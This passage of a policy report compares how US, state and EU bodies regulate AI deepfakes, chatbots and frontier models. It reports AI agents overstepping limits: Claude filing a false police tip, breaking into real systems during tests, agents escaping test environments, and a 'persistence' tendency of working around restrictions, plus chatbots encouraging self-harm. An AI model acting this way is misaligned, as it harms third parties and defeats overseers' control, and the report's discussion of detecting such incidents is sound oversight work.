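| Penalties depend on a side feature | No penalty yet | No penalty yet | No penalty yet | No ruling yet |
| The maker escapes and authorities pursue the user | Fails so far | Fails so far | Not tested | Fails so far |
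| Consumer protection law is the default | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| States act before Congress | Holds | Too early to judge | Holds | Holds so far |

The prediction about channels is the least accurate. No agency has a law about chatbots or web agents in the way that the FCC has one about phone calls, so bodies with general powers acted first. In Utah a licensing authority did sign the Doctronic agreement, but alongside the state's AI office, and the medical board became involved late. The prediction still seems to fail if it is narrowed to say that a specialist agency acts first wherever one exists, because the FDA does not appear to have acted on the Utah programs.

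Authorities are also pursuing AI makers much more than the deepfake cases suggested they would. In those cases, a person such as Kramer stood between the software company and the victim and was the obvious one to blame. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the user is the victim. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was running its own model. Florida's claim about school shooters is the clearest counterexample to the deepfake pattern, because a user did the harm and the state still sued the maker. But the makers may still avoid liability. No court appears to have held one liable in these cases, and the FTC's decision to cancel its order against Rytr shows that it is reluctant to blame a tool's maker for what customers do.

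The FTC's investigation, Florida's claim that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and the San Francisco lawsuit all rely on consumer protection law, as predicted. Utah is the exception because medicine already has a detailed licensing system, so the state had to relax specific rules before an AI could prescribe.

States have moved before Congress on chatbots and prescribing, and they are asking courts to limit frontier development while the Trump administration declines to regulate it on a large scale. A few states have also passed frontier AI laws. On agents, by contrast, the FTC was among the first authorities to act, and neither Congress nor the states have had much time to respond.

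It is too early to judge the prediction about penalties. The privacy promise in the Character.AI bankruptcy and the FTC's interest in marketing materials both fit it. The eight states' lawsuits will be the best test, because they seek financial penalties over what ChatGPT allegedly told people who then came to harm. The prediction fails if the states win on that ground, while a settlement over safety claims in OpenAI's advertising would support it.

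### Where deepfakes are a poor guide

Courts blocked several deepfake laws because they restricted political speech. The First Amendment is likely to be a smaller obstacle to a state law that limits a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, because such a law doesn't judge anyone's political message. The First Amendment will still matter for chatbots, whose output is words. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide continue. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to accept at that stage that the output was speech. The case settled before a higher court could consider the question.

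A robocall is also easy to notice. Confused voters were phoning back while Kramer's calls were still going out, but nobody in Philadelphia noticed Claude's tip for 81 days. The company's own staff may be the only people able to find incidents like the tip, and even they can miss some.

Anthropic's search for other serious incidents shows how hard this is. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of records the scan had missed and a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, according to the company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%,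 for Claude to review. The search found no other cases as severe.

No state attorney general has the staff to repeat a search like that, so officials depend on what companies choose to disclose or on subpoenas like the FTC's. Punishing every incident a company reports could discourage other companies from looking for incidents, but companies would have less reason to prevent incidents if none were punished.

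The laws used against Kramer worked after the event, through fines, damages and an order not to do it again. That is tolerable for a robocall that officials can correct before the polls open, but it makes little sense for a catastrophe. According to the San Francisco plaintiffs, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the prospect of damages cannot deter a company in the usual way, because it could never pay them in full.

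Some risks also fall outside every agency's expertise. The FCC understood phone networks well enough to trace Kramer's calls and put pressure on Lingo. The FTC's lawyers know deceptive advertising well, but judging whether a developer can contain thousands of AI agents takes different expertise. Self-improving AI is even further from any existing agency's work.

### The case for sector regulators

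Many people think the best regulators for AI are the ones that already oversee its uses. The British government took this view in a 2023 white paper that proposed to regulate the use of AI instead of the technology and left the work to existing regulators. On this view, a model's risk depends on how people use it. The same error rate might be acceptable in an app that recommends acne cream and intolerable in one that adjusts insulin, and a doctor can judge the difference better than an AI specialist.

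Utah provides some evidence for this. A medical board would know that some blood pressure drugs call for regular blood tests, so a renewal that looks routine may not be. Nolla worked with the board before its launch, and the resulting program covers a short list of low-risk treatments, with a doctor checking every early prescription. Doctronic's agreement, made without the board, covers nearly 200 medicines. The comparison proves little, because Doctronic renews prescriptions that doctors wrote while Nolla writes new ones, and Nolla might have started with acne creams even without the board's involvement. The board also licenses the profession whose work the AI would take over, so its objections may not be entirely about safety.

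The robocall cases also support relying on sector regulators, since the FCC knew its industry and had a law that applied. Regulators of banks, airlines and hospitals know their industries at least as well and can act on AI without waiting for Congress.

The argument is weaker for a product like Character.AI, where one conversation can involve entertainment, something close to therapy and a child's private data. A medical board could object to the "physician" character but not to the sale of the chats. And some problems don't arise from any particular use. Anthropic attributed most of its incidents to a general tendency it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company said it was changing Claude's training to reduce this. Sector regulators could each find the same tendency in their own field and write separate rules about it, but only a change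 in training would deal with the cause.

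## Proposals for dividing authority differently

Legislators and officials have proposed giving existing agencies wider powers, requiring agencies to cooperate, putting one body in charge of AI, and replacing state laws with a single federal one. Each would have changed only some of the deepfake and AI cases of 2023 to 2026.

### Bills on AI in federal campaign ads

In 2024 Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored one bill to require labels on campaign ads made with AI and another to ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates. Both had Republican co-sponsors, and the Senate Rules Committee took them up that May. Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, worried about free speech and the power of regulators, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. The committee approved the bills, but the full Senate failed to advance either,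 as Issue One noted at the time.

The ban returned in March 2025 as the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. LegiScan (2025) lists no action on the Senate version after its referral to the Rules Committee that month. The law firm Steptoe (2026) was still tracking it and a House companion in August 2026.

The 2024 version covered anyone who knowingly distributed such media in "Federal election activity", according to the law firm Mintz (2024). It would therefore have applied both to Steve Kramer, who worked alone, and to a super PAC. It would also have avoided the question of whether Ken Paxton was speaking *for* James Talarico when he put an invented monologue in Talarico's mouth. The candidate shown in a fake could have sued, so the ban would have had some force even while the FEC lacked a quorum.

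A court would probably apply to the federal bill the same strict free speech test that California's ban failed. The bill is more carefully written than California's law because it exempts satire without requiring a label, but Paxton would have claimed that exemption for his crayon scene.

A labeling rule would be easier to defend and would have replaced the differing state rules for congressional ads. But it would have done little to help Rebecca Cooke, since X had already labeled the videos that Derrick Van Orden made of her.

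Five Democratic senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026*, in June 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would ban false AI-made content meant to suppress votes, such as wrong dates or polling places, and deepfakes that target election workers for abuse, according to the Office of Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI*. The bill is close to the law Judge John Mendez suggested to California, so it has a better chance in court than a general ban.

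The FAIR Elections Act would probably have covered Kramer's robocall telling voters to "save" their vote, but not the attacks on Talarico and Cooke. It also wouldn't have covered Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman's robocall with a false warning about voting by mail, because they used no AI. A ban on lying about how to vote that applied to any technology would cover both robocalls, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove how someone made a recording.

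All these bills expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors who still want them passed will have to reintroduce them.

### What the FCC and FTC's agreement can do

Agencies can also cooperate without a new law. According to the FTC, the two agencies have followed an agreement with each other on telemarketing since 2003, and they signed a broader one on consumer protection in 2015. In the 2015 agreement, the FCC and the FTC promised to consult each other on investigations that touch the other's jurisdiction, meet regularly, and share investigative techniques and tools (Benton Institute, *FCC-FTC Consumer Protection Memorandum of Understanding*, 2015). They signed another agreement in April 2024, three months after the fake Biden calls. In the FTC's announcement, Lina Khan, then its chair, named robocalls and AI voice cloning fraud among the targets.

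The arrangement suits the policing of scam calls because each agency has a power the other lacks. The FTC can pursue companies that sell by deceit, and the FCC can punish phone companies for how they carry calls. In April 2020 the agencies jointly warned three companies that were letting coronavirus scam calls into the country. If the companies did not stop within 48 hours, the FCC would allow other networks to block all their traffic. The FCC made the same threat to Lingo four years later.

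A similar agreement between the FCC and the FEC would have helped with the broadcast labels, though not with posts on X. The two chairs could have argued about jurisdiction before Jessica Rosenworcel announced her plan, and perhaps settled on one definition of AI-generated content. But courts do not enforce these agreements, and a new chair can ignore them.

The division of authority between agencies can change quickly. The agencies signed the 2024 agreement because the FCC had just restored net neutrality, which changed their respective powers over internet providers. A federal appeals court struck down the net neutrality rules in January 2025.

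### Putting one agency in charge

Several senators have called for a new regulator. In 2023, Michael Bennet and Peter Welch proposed a five-member commission for digital platforms, with power over AI products. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals.

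A licensing body would have made more difference to AI agents than to deepfakes. Before Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, it could have required Anthropic to contain its models during testing as a condition of its license. It could also order changes to a model's training, which a medical board cannot do. But a license for the most powerful general-purpose models would not have covered a voice-cloning company like Eleven Labs. Licensing every voice-cloning tool would burden small companies, and people could still download unlicensed software from abroad.

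The closest thing the federal government has to a lead body is the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced in early October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A month later, the Justice Department formed a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI and to be its main link to Clayton's group (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

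A president can coordinate agencies this way but cannot create a power to license or fine companies. The administration does not seem to want such a power. When it released an executive order and an industry accord on September 29, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

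Critics of a new agency worry that the largest developers would capture it, or that its staff would know less about medicine or elections than existing regulators do. A single commission with sole charge of AI could also lose its quorum, as the FEC did in May 2025, and would then be unable to issue rules or vote on enforcement in any part of the field. The Supreme Court's decision in Rebecca Slaughter's case would also make it hard for Congress to protect the new commissioners from dismissal.

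### Offices responsible for frontier models

California, New York and the European Union have already made particular offices responsible for the most advanced models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general enforces the law.

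SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the Philadelphia tip. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The tip, a form submitted on a police website and filtered as spam, meets none of these conditions.

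New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a separate unit to enforce New York's AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

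The EU went furthest toward a single regulator by making the European Commission responsible for general-purpose models under its AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

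€40 billion × 0.03 = €1.2 billion

Even so, the Commission may lack authority over some of the incidents that worry people most. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption covers such testing.

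The lawyers have a reasonable case. The act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the companies meant these tests to stay inside closed environments. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into someone else's server has plainly reached the real world. The exemption would also be a poor defense for incidents like the Philadelphia tip, because customers were already using Claude Haiku 4.5 when it filled in the form. The Commission seems willing to pursue the question. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

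The EU also divides authority over AI. The AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. Mario Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report to the Commission counted the Act among the rules that weigh on European technology companies.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace the states' differing AI laws with one light national policy. Its stated reasons are that state laws form a patchwork, might make developers build "ideological bias" into models, and interfere with interstate commerce. The order does not itself preempt any state law, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out. Only Congress, or an agency using power from Congress, can do that. The order assigns tasks to four agencies.

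| Agency | Task in the order | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Challenge state AI laws in court | Has taken part in cases against Colorado and Minnesota, with no known ruling for it |
| Commerce Department | List burdensome state laws and deny those states leftover broadband money | Delayed its guidance in March; no list appears to be in force |
| FCC | Consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state laws | The chair promised a proceeding; no standard appears to have followed |
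| FTC | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws on AI output | Proposed a policy statement in July; no final version appears to exist |

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause because companies would have to consider race, sex and religion to avoid unequal results. In May, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one focused on notifying the people affected. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but legislators had already delayed the law after complaints from industry.

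In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, as it had in 2024 to support the League of Women Voters against Kramer.

The order gives the Commerce Department leverage over states by making those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the about $21 billion that remained in a federal program to extend broadband. The department also has to say which laws are onerous. In March its telecommunications agency, NTIA, missed the deadline for guidance on the funding, saying it needed longer to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). In September the agency said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment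 Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

The funding threat has worked without the guidance. *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) describes how legislators in a Republican state halted their AI bills in May, while the definition of an onerous law was still pending. A state could contest the threat by arguing that Congress created the program to build internet connections and attached no condition about AI.

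The FCC's claim to authority is the weakest. Even before the order, it had asked whether state laws that "govern or limit uses of AI" obstruct telecommunications. Industry groups pointed to section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars states from shutting companies out of telecommunications, according to PYMNTS. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia replied that their AI laws were not "remotely related" to operating telecommunications networks, as quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. The Congressional Research Service had concluded that the FCC can preempt state law only where it has jurisdiction over the service, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

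FedScoop reported that Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, told a lawmaker the commission would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes". In 2024 he had argued that the FCC could not make TV stations label AI in political ads, a subject much closer to its work than AI developers' safety reports.

In July the FTC's two commissioners proposed a statement, based on Section 5, saying that an AI company may be deceiving customers if it distorts a model's output for an undisclosed ideological purpose. The FTC added that a state law pushing companies to do this is preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its example was a Colorado law that the state had already replaced.

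EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) asked the FTC to abandon the statement, and EPIC says the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that government should not be "the arbiter of truth". The theory is also weak because it concerns undisclosed changes, so a company could obey both the state and the FTC by telling its customers what it had changed.

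Six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Whether election deepfake laws are at risk

None of the four agencies appears to have used the order against an election deepfake law. The order names only Colorado's act, but the law firm Baker Botts counted state deepfake laws among those the order could reach, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

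Laws that require labels look more vulnerable to the executive order than bans on intentional deception do. The order tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and a law requiring campaigns to label their ads could fit that description. The FTC's theory applies less well to label laws, because a label on a fake makes the ad more accurate. For now, private plaintiffs such as Christopher Kohls and the Babylon Bee threaten these laws much more than the federal government does.

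### One federal law for the whole country

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order cannot do. In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barred states from regulating "the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

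Many state officials also want a federal law. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The dispute is mainly over what would happen to state laws.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, and protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

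The bill would therefore threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act much more than the laws on election deepfakes, which mostly apply to the people who make or distribute a fake. The states' lawsuits over chatbots would probably survive too, because they rely largely on general consumer protection law. The bill could pose a greater threat to the deepfake laws if a court read "developer" broadly, for instance to include a campaign that customizes a model.

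In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protects people more than the federal law does. The TCPA already works this way for recorded calls within a state. The idea is harder to apply to incident reports. If the federal law gave developers five days to report a wide range of incidents, and New York gave them three days to report a narrower range, a court would have to decide which law was more protective.

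If a stricter override had displaced New Hampshire's laws on political calls without replacing their remedies, the three voters would have lost most of their award against Kramer. But a single standard would spare campaigns from complying with each state's rules.

### The Congress that begins in January

Democrats won both houses in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas are the most certain part of that forecast because committees can issue them without the president's approval. A committee could ask the Justice Department why it has not sued Kramer, or ask AI companies for records of incidents that states cannot find on their own.

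New statutes will be harder. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely because campaign groups that favor AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It also noted that any bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. A law on frontier developers may be easier to negotiate than one on campaign ads, because Obernolte and Trahan already have a bipartisan text and the White House wants a national standard.

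A federal ban on candidate deepfakes will have at least one new supporter in the Senate, because Talarico, who tried to pass such a ban in Texas before Paxton's ad, won the seat. The president, whose side made most of the AI ads in 2026, would also have to sign it.
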